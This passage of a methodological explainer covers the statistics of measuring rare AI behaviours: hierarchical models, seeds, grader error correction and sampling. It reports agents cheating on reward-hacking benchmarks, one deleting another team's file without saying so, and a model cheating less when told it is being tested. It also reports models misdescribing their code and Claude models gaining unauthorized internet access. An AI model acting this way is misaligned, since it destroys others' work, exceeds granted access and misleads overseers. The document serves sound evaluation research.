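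Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted such models to about 30,000 agent runs. Their factors included the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. They measured reliability as the share of variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. With unlimited tasks, that share is

σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(model × scaffold) / number of scaffolds).

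The second variance measures how much a model's advantage depends on the scaffold. If the two variances are equal, reliability cannot exceed 0.67 with two scaffolds or 0.91 with ten, however many tasks there are. Most of the tests had only two or three scaffolds, and Hardy and colleagues calculated that infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. A safety study that tries thousands of prompts under one system prompt or one scaffold has the same problem if its claim is about the model in general.

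### Sampling seeds, training seeds and graders

"We used three seeds" can mean several things. A new sampling seed gives another sample from the same model. A training seed controls the randomness in training, such as the order of the examples, so a new one gives a different model. An AI grader adds more randomness if it can score the same response differently when run again.

Repeated sampling from one trained model does not measure how much training runs differ. Suppose a training method produces models with an average rate of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between training seeds. Leaving aside variation between prompts, 10,000 samples from one trained model estimate the method's average with a standard error of 1.01 points. Taking 2,000 samples from each of five trained models reduces the standard error to 0.47 points. With one model per method, a comparison of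 two such methods has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and taking more samples from each model cannot reduce it below that.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure computer code, with two seeds each, to see whether the models would give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers compared each model with a version trained on secure code, using 720 responses per model. Two models became significantly worse on both seeds, and three did so on only one. For those three, a study with a single seed could have reported a significant result or a nonsignificant one, depending on the seed.

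However, significance on one seed and not the other is weak evidence that the seeds differ. On a ten-point scale, Llama-3.1-70B became worse by 0.99 points on one seed, which was not significant, and by 2.06 on the other, which was. DeepSeek-V3.1 counted as consistent, although its two results, 3.06 and 4.42, were further apart. Two seeds are also too few to measure the variation well. A 95 percent interval based on two trained models extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the average, compared with 1.96 for a large sample. *Sparse Binary Reward Degrades Agent Uncertainty Quantification in Multi-Seed Evaluation* reports an agent that succeeded in 36 percent of tasks with one training seed and produced severely degenerate output with another. The interval for its success rate ran from −13 to 65 percent.

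A claim about one finished model does not need several training runs. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) notes that resampling test data leaves out training variation but suits a model that is about to be deployed.

Grader randomness can be small even when the choice of grader matters. In Schreiber and Goldstein's checks, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its own score 94 percent of the time but agreed only moderately with GPT-4.1-mini. Rerunning one grader measures its consistency, and having a second grader score the same responses, with grader as a crossed factor in the hierarchical model, also shows how much the result depends on the choice of grader.

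### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package for applying hierarchical models to AI evaluations. The package comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. It fits the models with Bayesian methods, drawing thousands of plausible values for each parameter and reporting the narrowest range that contains 95 percent of them.

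In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding problems and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated scores were 47 percent (44 to 49) on coding and 84 percent (83 to 85) on reasoning. Pooling all the answers gives about 78 percent, because most questions test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate lies midway between the two scores because its estimand is the average over areas rather than over questions. A simple average of the two scores gives nearly the same result.

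Luettgau and colleagues also say that conventional standard errors were much narrower than their intervals, but their charts compare bars of one standard error with 95 percent intervals. Ordinary 95 percent intervals for the same data are 44 to 50 and 83 to 85 percent, almost identical to those from HiBayES. In the second example, comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four tests, t-tests and the hierarchical model found the same two differences. With thousands of answers and moderate rates, the hierarchical model made little difference to the results.

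In the third example, four models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test for AI assistants, about ten times per setting, for a total of 11,650 runs. The models solved most tasks either every time or never. A beta-binomial statistical model predicted the data better than a plain binomial one. The analysis also found that more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level but did not help o1 on hard tasks. The statistical model that omitted reasoning effort was also a plain binomial, so its poor fit could come from either difference. The estimated effects are therefore better evidence about the role of reasoning effort.

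One of the package's decision rules is unsafe for rare behaviors. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two models perform equally if one model's interval lies inside the other's. Suppose one model has no hits in 100 samples and another has none in 1,000. With uniform priors, the intervals are 0 to 2.9 percent and 0 to 0.3 percent, so the models count as equal under this rule. Yet the first model's rate could easily be ten times the second's. Showing equivalence requires a margin chosen in advance, as in a non-inferiority test.

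### Comparisons with simpler methods

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, compared hierarchical models with ordinary intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. One of these, the cluster bootstrap, repeatedly resamples whole groups of related results. On an agent test, its estimates shifted substantially when the amount of data changed. The hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

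Stable estimates are an advantage when each run is expensive, but they can still be inaccurate, because a strong prior holds estimates steady even when they are wrong. For a rare behavior, a more useful test would be a simulation in which the true rates are known and a few prompts produce most of the failures.

NIST makes a more cautious case for mixed models in its report AI 800-3, based on 22 language models and three standard tests. For generalized accuracy, the mixed models gave scores similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. Keller and colleagues also used simulated data to check that the estimates were correct. The gain in precision depends on extra assumptions, and NIST claims it only for well-specified models.

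The mixed models also showed a difference between two reasoning tasks, one with word problems about tables and one on logical fallacies, even though the language models scored about 83 percent on both. On the table problems, the language models answered each question more consistently, but their scores varied more from question to question. Repeating the same questions therefore adds less information about the table task than about the fallacy task. In a safety test, separating these two kinds of variation would show whether a 2 percent failure rate comes from occasional failures on many prompts or frequent failures on a few.

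### Beta mixtures for few trials

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) uses a hierarchical model to predict what would happen in more attempts than have been run. Calculating this directly from the measured rate works badly. If a prompt produces the behavior in 2 percent of samples, five samples will contain no instance of it 90 percent of the time. The measured rate is then zero, which predicts no instances in 60 attempts, although the true chance of at least one is 70 percent.

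The method first estimates the distribution of success rates across all prompts. It fits a mixture of one to four beta distributions, choosing the number with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters. The fitted distribution gives the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, or that all of them do, for any number of attempts.

The method was tested on 104 combinations of a model and a test, with 80 recorded attempts per question. Five attempts per question were used to predict results for 60, and the predictions were compared with estimates from all 80. The mean error fell from 12.9 to 4.8 percentage points on one collection of math tests, from 14.8 to 6.6 on another, and from 13.7 to 1.4 on a set of 3,600 graduate-level questions. A direct unbiased formula was more accurate when at least as many attempts were available as the prediction covered.

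The criterion chose a single beta distribution in 95 percent of fits, so most of the improvement came from the ordinary beta-binomial model rather than the mixture. On one 30-question math test, all 60 of the method's 95 percent intervals contained the reference value, but they were 25 to 30 points wide. The intervals also included uncertainty from the choice of questions, while the reference value came from the same 30 questions, so this result does not show how reliable the intervals would be for new questions.

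Tironi and colleagues tested only reasoning tasks, and very low rates are harder to estimate. Suppose 1 percent of prompts trigger a behavior half the time, and the other prompts either all have a rate of zero or all have a rate of 0.01 percent. In a test of 1,000 prompts with five samples each, the low-rate prompts would add only half an occurrence on average, so the two cases would usually look the same. With 1,000 attempts per prompt, the behavior would appear on 1 percent of prompts in the first case and about 10 percent in the second. The model's prediction would depend largely on the assumed shape of the beta distribution near zero.

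### When nearly every count is zero

As with ρ, a few hits provide little information about how prompts differ. Pateras, Nikolakopoulos and Roes (2020), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in a sparse‐event meta‐analysis*, describe the same difficulty in combining small medical trials, where Bayesian results are sensitive to the prior for the variation between trials. *Interval estimation of the overall treatment effect in a meta-analysis* found that informative priors reduced the bias in estimates of that variation, but coverage was still poor at very low event rates.

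A strong prior can determine the conclusion. In a simulation by Longjohn and colleagues, model B is slightly better than model A on one of three tasks. A bootstrap interval for the difference includes zero, while a Bayesian interval excludes it and correctly favors B. But the prior assumed 52.5 percent accuracy for B and 50 percent for A, and it carried as much weight as about 4,000 answers per task. The test data included only 200 answers per model on the task where B is better.

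Pooling can also hide a single dangerous prompt. Suppose the typical prompt has a rate of 0.1 percent and one prompt produces three hits in ten samples. The table shows that prompt's most probable log-odds, converted to a rate, for different standard deviations between prompts.

| Standard deviation between prompts (log-odds) | Estimate after 3 hits in 10 | Estimate after 30 hits in 100 |
|---|---|---|
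| 0.5 | 0.2% | 10.8% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 24.2% |
| 2 | 16.8% | 28.5% |

With a standard deviation of 0.5, the model attributes three hits in ten almost entirely to chance. In the GAIA example, HiBayES used a prior that gives only a 0.006 percent probability to a standard deviation between tasks above 2. The beta-binomial layer in that example can account for extra variation, but a plain logistic model with the same prior could hide the one prompt that truly fails by shrinking its estimate toward the average.

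Dropping the pooling creates other problems. Kristoffersen, Helgeland and colleagues (2018), in *Observed to expected or logistic regression to identify hospitals*, gave each hospital its own parameter to find those with unusually high death rates. The standard estimate does not exist for a hospital with no deaths, because its log-odds are minus infinity, so they used David Firth's correction, which keeps the estimate finite. Even so, the power to identify a high-mortality hospital was only about 20 percent with 60 patients, compared with 80 percent with 500. Power is even lower for a prompt with ten samples.

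Austin (2008), in *Bayes rules for optimally using Bayesian hierarchical regression models in provider profiling*, suggests flagging a hospital based on the probability that its death rate exceeds an acceptable level. If missing a bad hospital does k times as much harm as a false alarm, flagging hospitals when that probability is above 1/(k + 1) minimizes expected harm. Similarly, a developer who considers missing a bad prompt 99 times as harmful as a false alarm would investigate prompts with a probability above 1 percent. The low threshold helps offset shrinkage, although the probability still depends on the prior.

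### Checking the prior and the pooling

Before fitting the model, the analyst can simulate data from the prior alone. If almost no simulated data set contains a prompt that fails 30 percent of the time, the prior practically rules out such prompts. The analyst can then fit the model with several priors for the variation between prompts and report how much the results change. If the upper limit triples under an equally reasonable prior, the data are not sufficient to determine it.

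A posterior predictive check simulates new data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. Good statistics to compare are the largest number of hits on any one prompt and the number of prompts with repeated hits. The average rate is a poor one because most models reproduce it. With a typical rate of 0.1 percent and a standard deviation of 0.5, fewer than one in 2,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 prompts would contain a prompt with three or more hits in ten samples. Finding such a prompt in the real data would be strong evidence that the model is wrong.

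The usual diagnostics for Bayesian software cannot replace these checks. They show whether the program has properly explored the range of plausible parameter values, and it can do that even when the model is bad.

The most direct check is to print each prompt's raw hits beside its pooled estimate and draw more samples wherever the two are inconsistent. In the example above, a hundred new samples from the suspicious prompt would usually be enough to show which is closer to its true rate. The analyst should report the new samples separately, because the decision to draw them depended on the first result.

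### When a clustered interval is enough

If the researcher only wants an average over many independently chosen prompts, and the hits are spread over a good number of them, a clustered standard error is easier to explain than a hierarchical model and needs no prior. The same is true when comparing two models on the same prompts. A hierarchical model is worth the extra work when the data are uneven, when several factors are crossed, or when the researcher needs estimates for individual prompts or tasks.

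The hierarchical bootstrap is an intermediate option. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) applies it to agents that operate computer programs. For each program, the procedure resamples scenarios, then configurations within each scenario, then runs within each configuration, and repeats this many times to obtain an interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* notes that bootstrap intervals behave erratically with small samples and extreme rates, and proposes adding small artificial counts to stabilize them. Without these counts, a bootstrap interval has zero width when there are no hits, as a clustered interval does.

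When at most one prompt produces any hits, an exact limit on the share of prompts that trigger the behavior is a better main result than any of these intervals. Researchers can also report a hierarchical estimate if they show the results under several priors.

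## How small prompt sets make published rates unstable

On December 1, 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent whose task was to free up space in a shared build cache. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

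The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments. A scenario can have several variants. Each variant is a prompt, and each model attempts it five times, giving five samples per prompt.

| Model | Cheating rate | Same total as cheating in every run of |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.2 scenarios |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 0.3 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1.0 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 1.0 scenarios |
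| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2.0 scenarios |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 12.7 scenarios |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 15.7 scenarios |

### One scenario out of 25

Faisal writes that Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of scenarios, but there were 25 scenarios, and 0.8 percent of 25 is a fifth of a scenario. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Astra would score exactly 0.8 percent if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24, or if it cheated in eight of every thousand runs on every scenario.

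If every scenario had a single variant, each model would have 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8 percent. Sol scored 1.1 percent, so some scenarios must have more than one variant. Extra variants give a better estimate of how often a model cheats within a scenario, but they do not add scenarios.

A single scenario can change a model's score by up to 4 percentage points, which is more than the gap between Astra and Fable (3.3 points) or between Fable and Neon (3.9 points). If Fable's score came almost entirely from one scenario in which it always cheated, removing that scenario would lower its rate from 4.1 percent to about 0.1 percent, below Astra's.

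### Gaps that would survive new scenarios

If Gray Swan wrote 25 new scenarios of the same kind, whether the ranking stayed the same would depend on how widely each model's cheating is spread over the scenarios. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5, which gives some indication of that spread. If this is a 95 percent interval that allows for the choice of scenarios, the standard error is about 1.7 points. The standard error would be nearly the same (1.6 points) if Opus cheated in a fifth of the runs in five scenarios and never in the other 20. If Opus instead cheated in every run of one scenario and almost never elsewhere, it would be 3.9 points.

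The table gives the gaps between models in standard errors. The third column assumes every model's cheating is about as spread out as the Opus interval implies. The last column assumes the cheating is concentrated in as few scenarios as the score allows. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96 standard errors.

| Comparison | Gap (points) | Standard errors, spread out | Standard errors, concentrated |
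|---|---|---|---|
| Astra and Fable 5.2 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 and Neon | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Astra and Neon | 7.2 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.8 | 11.7 | 5.0 |

The gap between Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash is large under either assumption, so it would almost certainly appear again with a new set of scenarios. The gap between Astra and Neon would probably reappear only if cheating is spread across scenarios, and the two smallest gaps could easily disappear or reverse. These figures are rough because 25 scenarios are few for a normal approximation. They also treat the models' results as independent, although a paired comparison on the shared scenarios could be more precise. If scenarios in the same environment share a loophole, the 11 environments are the real clusters and the standard errors are larger.

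Astra's 0.8 percent lies below the Opus interval and Neon's 8.0 percent lies just above it, but this doesn't show that Opus differs from either, because their scores are also uncertain. With the spread-out assumption, Opus differs from Astra by 1.8 standard errors and from Neon by 1.4, the same as Fable.

The seven lowest scores all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. This pattern is stronger evidence than the order within the group, but weaker than seven independent results would be. Models from one company share training methods, and a set of scenarios that happens to suit one may suit the others.

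Gray Swan would need about 60 scenarios to detect the gap between Astra and Fable with 80 percent power if cheating is spread out across scenarios, and about 340 if each scenario made a model cheat either always or never. For the gap between Fable and Neon, the numbers are about 105 and 580.

### Results from other scenarios

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied on Gray Swan's test but differed widely on another set of scenarios. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable cheated in about 10 percent of runs on an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs, and Opus in about 30 percent. Fable's rate was near zero in almost every environment, and two environments accounted for most of its cheating. If its cheating on Gray Swan's test is similarly concentrated, the last column of the table above is the more realistic one.

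The two benchmarks may also define cheating differently. Some of the runs that counted against Fable in the Goodhart Labs benchmark involved false descriptions of its own code. The results are tentative, as the post acknowledges, and don't establish that Opus is the worse model, but they show that a tie on 25 scenarios is weak evidence of how two models will compare on another set.

Task difficulty also matters. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with built-in shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Simple changes that made the environments harder to exploit reduced the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7 percent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent. A score as low as Astra's can therefore reflect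 well-protected environments as well as an honest model.

### One answer compared with twenty

The result for the same prompt can change from one run to the next. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often this happens with 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, given to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 responses in total. An AI grader labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the responses to 18 to 28 percent of the prompts received more than one label.

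For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also found that a single response had the same label as the majority of the 20 responses 92.5 percent of the time. With the temperature fixed and the majority of five seeds as the reference, agreement was 98.7 percent at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. Agreement was below 100 percent even at temperature 0 because both the arithmetic on graphics processors and the grader can vary slightly between runs. At that temperature, Llama gave identical text for all five seeds on only 73.4 percent of the prompts.

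The 92.5 percent figure is the average share of a prompt's responses that have its most common label. Larsen concludes that single-sample testing misclassifies about 7.5 percent of prompts, and recommends at least three samples per prompt, which raises agreement to 95.1 percent. This approach makes sense for finding each prompt's usual result, but the majority label hides rare failures. If a model complies with a harmful request in one of 20 responses, the majority label is "refuse", and the harmful response counts as a disagreement with the correct answer, although it is the only response that shows the model can comply.

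The table shows how voting affects a test in which every prompt has the same rate of harmful responses. For simplicity, it uses only two labels, harmful and harmless.

| Harmful responses per prompt | Prompts labeled harmful from one sample | From a majority of 3 | From a majority of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | under 0.001% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 1.7% |

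One sample per prompt gives the right average rate, but taking a vote across several samples pushes it toward zero. Researchers who draw several samples per prompt should therefore average the results, as Gray Swan does.

Larsen also suggests that evaluators who use different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This risk is serious for individual prompts but small for the average over 876 prompts. Llama fully complied in 5.9 percent of responses. If each prompt is sampled once, the standard error of that average from changing seeds alone is at most 0.8 percentage points. With only 25 prompts, it would be at most 4.7 points.

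The choice of prompts affects Larsen's average much more. The 112 requests about copyrighted material had a compliance rate of 45.9 percent, so they add 5.9 points to the average over all 876 prompts. A test with half as many copyright requests would give a much lower rate for the same model. The 15 prompts about self-harm, by contrast, almost always received the same label.

### Changes in wording

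A prompt set also fixes one wording of each request, and that wording can greatly affect the result. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used the model Grok-3 to write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt at a jailbreak. They then estimated how likely several open models were to give a harmful response to each version. To measure very low probabilities, they sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of each model and corrected for the difference.

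Rewording a request often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The table compares one original request, which asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, with the paraphrase that each model was most likely to answer harmfully.

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00001% | 28% |
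| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02% | 45% |

These are the most extreme of 25 paraphrases, so the typical change is smaller. The lowest estimates are also uncertain, because checking a rate of one in ten million by direct sampling would take many millions of responses. The high estimates are easier to check. Angell and colleagues directly sampled responses to the paraphrases with the highest estimates and, as predicted, found harmful responses after fewer samples.

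Suppose a request can be worded 25 ways, and one wording produces a harmful response 28 percent of the time while the others almost never do. The average rate across all the wordings is 1.1 percent, but a test that uses one wording chosen at random will measure a rate near zero 24 times out of 25 and near 28 percent the other time.

Some changes in wording affect what the task means. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to play chess as a test of its ability. The model used a chess engine in all 20 runs. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five runs. If the definition had no effect, the chance of this split would be about one in 53,000, so five runs were enough to show a difference. The original wording left open whether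 available tools were part of the model's ability. The 100 percent rate therefore measures a response to an ambiguous instruction, and it is unclear how much of it should count as cheating.

Adding a sentence to a prompt can also reveal the task's purpose without changing the task. In one environment, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 cheats less with either wording, but the added line doubles its estimated improvement over Fable 5.1 from 23 to 46 percentage points.

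### A fixed test or a wider class of situations

A cheating rate of 0.8 percent can describe Astra's behavior on Gray Swan's 25 scenarios or estimate how often Astra cheats in similar situations. The first reading needs fewer assumptions. All the models faced the same scenarios, so the comparison between them is fair, and Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios rather than drawing them at random from a larger collection. An error bar for "all such scenarios" treats them as a random sample from a population that nobody has defined.

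Even on a fixed test, the measured rate is exact only for the runs that took place. Suppose Astra cheated in only one four-variant scenario, in four of that scenario's 20 runs. The exact 95 percent interval for that scenario is 5.7 to 43.7 percent. If the rate on the other 24 scenarios is zero, Astra's rate on the fixed test could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.7 percent.

However, most people care about these 25 scenarios mainly for what they suggest about a model's behavior elsewhere. Angell and colleagues argue that safety tests exist to predict how models will respond to new queries after release. Cawley (2026) extends this to higher-stakes settings in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter told TechCrunch that users want to know there is "reasonable alignment in there by default", which also concerns behavior beyond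 a single test. A company choosing an agent for its own work needs results that apply beyond the tested scenarios, and so does a journalist who writes that one model cheats less than another.

Generalizing from the test scenarios to a wider class requires a description of that class and some reason to think the scenarios represent it. New wordings of familiar requests are a much narrower class than new requests. Angell and colleagues successfully predicted the highest risks in one part of their paraphrase collection from another part, but they split the 7,725 paraphrases at random, so almost every request had wordings in both parts. Their result therefore supports predictions about new wordings but provides little evidence about new requests.

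Generalizing from the tested scenarios to new ones also requires a wider interval. If one of 25 randomly chosen scenarios triggers cheating, the exact 95 percent interval for the share of all such scenarios that trigger it is 0.1 to 20.4 percent. If a model cheats in a fifth of its runs on each triggering scenario, its average rate across all scenarios could be as high as 4.1 percent. Astra's true rate on new scenarios could therefore equal Fable's score on Gray Swan's scenarios.

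## Grading errors when the behavior is rare

The intervals so far treat every flag as correct. If the grader makes mistakes, a larger test only gives a more precise estimate of how often the grader flags something, which can be far from how often the behavior occurs.

### False flags at a rate of 0.1 percent

A grader's sensitivity is the rate at which it flags samples that have the behavior, and its specificity is the rate at which it leaves samples without the behavior unflagged. The false positive rate is one minus the specificity. The share of flags that are correct depends on the sensitivity, the specificity, and how common the behavior is.

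Suppose a model shows a behavior in 0.1 percent of samples, and the grader has 90 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false positive rate. In 100,000 samples, 100 show the behavior and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 that don't. The measured rate is therefore 1.09 percent, almost eleven times the true rate, and only 8 percent of the flags are correct.

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are true |
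|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.9% |

False flags also make differences between models harder to detect. If a second model misbehaves twice as often, at 0.2 percent, its measured rate is 1.18 percent. Detecting that difference with 80 percent power takes about 222,000 samples per model, compared with 23,500 for a perfect grader.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. For the grader above, false positives and false negatives cancel at a true rate of 9.1 percent. The measured rate can therefore be accurate even when many labels are wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an AI judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but its measured rate was off by only 4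 percentage points.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the grader's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Let p be the true rate, f the share of samples flagged, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Flags come either from samples with the behavior or from samples without it:

f = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

Collecting the terms with p gives f = (Se + Sp − 1) × p + (1 − Sp), and therefore

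p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it gives (0.0109 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 0.1 percent. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the formula fails when Se + Sp = 1, because the grader is then as likely to flag a sample without the behavior as one with it.

The correction widens the interval because dividing by Se + Sp − 1 magnifies the random error in f. That error is already large because most flags are false. With 10,000 samples and exactly known error rates, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.12 percentage points, compared with 0.03 for a perfect grader. The grader flags 109 samples on average, but about 18 percent of the time it flags fewer than 100, which makes the corrected rate negative. Setting a negative estimate to zero gives a possible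 rate, but the report should still include an upper limit.

Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticize the correction for often giving negative rates and for treating the error rates as known. In practice, researchers estimate them by comparing the grader's labels with human ones. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the standard error:

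√(f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Here n is the number of samples the grader labels, m₀ is the number of hand-checked negatives (samples that people have confirmed do not show the behavior) and m₁ is the number of hand-checked positives. When p is tiny, the last term, which comes from uncertainty about sensitivity, almost vanishes. Uncertainty about specificity still matters a great deal.

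### How many negatives to check by hand

The table shows how far the corrected rate could be off because of uncertainty about specificity alone, even if the grader labels unlimited samples. The true rate is again 0.1 percent.

| Hand-checked negatives | Expected false flags among them | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | ±0.69 |
| 10,000 | 100 | ±0.22 |
| 48,000 | 480 | ±0.10 |
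| 192,000 | 1,920 | ±0.05 |

It takes about 48,000 negatives to make the margin of error as small as the rate. People who read that many random samples would find about 48 real cases and could estimate the rate to within 0.03 percentage points without a grader. Based on Lee and colleagues' comparison of the two approaches, this grader would improve on human labels alone only if its false positive rate were below about 0.07 percent. AI graders are more competitive at moderate rates, but the result still depends on the task. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tried beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini did on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

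Published checks often use far fewer labeled examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected for the errors of a classifier that had correctly labeled 61 of 70 positives and 91 of 94 negatives. The exact 95 percent interval for its false positive rate is 0.7 to 9 percent. If such a classifier flagged 5 percent of the data, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 5 percent. The judge of recommended titles had only three labels to estimate specificity on one data set, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

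A classifier that makes no errors on the check can still have a false positive rate high enough to matter. By the rule of three, if it raises no false flags on 3,000 negatives, the 95 percent upper bound on its false positive rate is 0.1 percent. A rate that high could still produce as many false flags as there are real cases. The AI reviewer study calculated its intervals by simulating new values from the observed error rates. If the classifier had labeled all 94 negatives correctly, that simulation would have treated its specificity as exactly 100 percent. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one correct and one incorrect label to each group before calculating the interval.

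### Reviewing the flags and some of the rest

Having people review every flagged sample and a random share of the unflagged ones is more efficient. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes the general design, in which an AI model grades everything and people grade a subset chosen with known probabilities. Each human label is then weighted by the inverse of its sample's selection probability, a method that Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952.

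In the example with 100,000 samples, people review all 1,089 flagged samples and confirm 90 cases. They also review 2,000 of the 98,911 unflagged samples, so each of these represents 98,911/2,000, or about 49.5, unflagged samples. If one of the 2,000 shows the behavior, the estimate is 90 + 49.5 cases, or 0.14 percent. If none does, the estimate is 0.09 percent, but the unflagged samples could still contain up to about 148 more cases. Dividing 90 by the 3,089 reviewed samples, without weights, would give 2.9 percent, about 29 times the true rate.

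The two-stage review has a standard error of about 0.024 points. Using the same 3,089 human labels to estimate the error rates for a Rogan–Gladen correction would give a standard error of about 0.2 points. The two-stage review is more precise because people remove the false flags directly, so only the missed cases have to be estimated.

If the grader gives a score instead of a yes or no, reviewers can check a larger share of the unflagged samples with high scores. Suppose nine of the ten missed cases are among the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged samples. Reviewing 1,000 of those and 1,000 of the rest, with weights of 5 and 94 respectively, halves the uncertainty about the number of missed cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a risk score this way, only to choose what to review and never as a label. Every sample needs some chance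 of selection, because weighting can't correct for cases that could never be reviewed.

Reviewers should not see the grader's verdict before assigning their own labels. The labeling form in the study of recommended titles showed the verdict, an acknowledged limitation that could have biased the human labels toward the grader's.

Reviewing only flagged samples is especially risky when the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that found about a fifth of the known failure patterns in agents that handle transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, so the Rogan–Gladen correction had no flags to adjust. If a grader catches 20 percent of cases, 1,000 samples without a flag rule out only behavior rates above about 1.5 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for a perfect grader.

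### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were doing hacking exercises that were supposed to be simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The AI agent used to collect transcripts that might have involved internet access had missed some, and these contained a fourth incident. A more sensitive grader would not have found it, because the grader never received those transcripts.

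Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent, that showed signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. In the second, Claude reviewed all the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging but limited evidence about the search's sensitivity. Even if the four were a random selection of all incidents, the result would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the search catches at least 47 percent of them. The four were also very similar, since they all came from exercises built by the same outside partner.

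A random check of the unflagged transcripts could not settle the question, because if people read 3,000 of those 472 million and found nothing, up to about 472,000 incidents could remain. A better reason to trust the first stage is that an agent attacking a system over the internet will usually leave an address in its transcript. Planting artificial incidents among the transcripts would test both stages.

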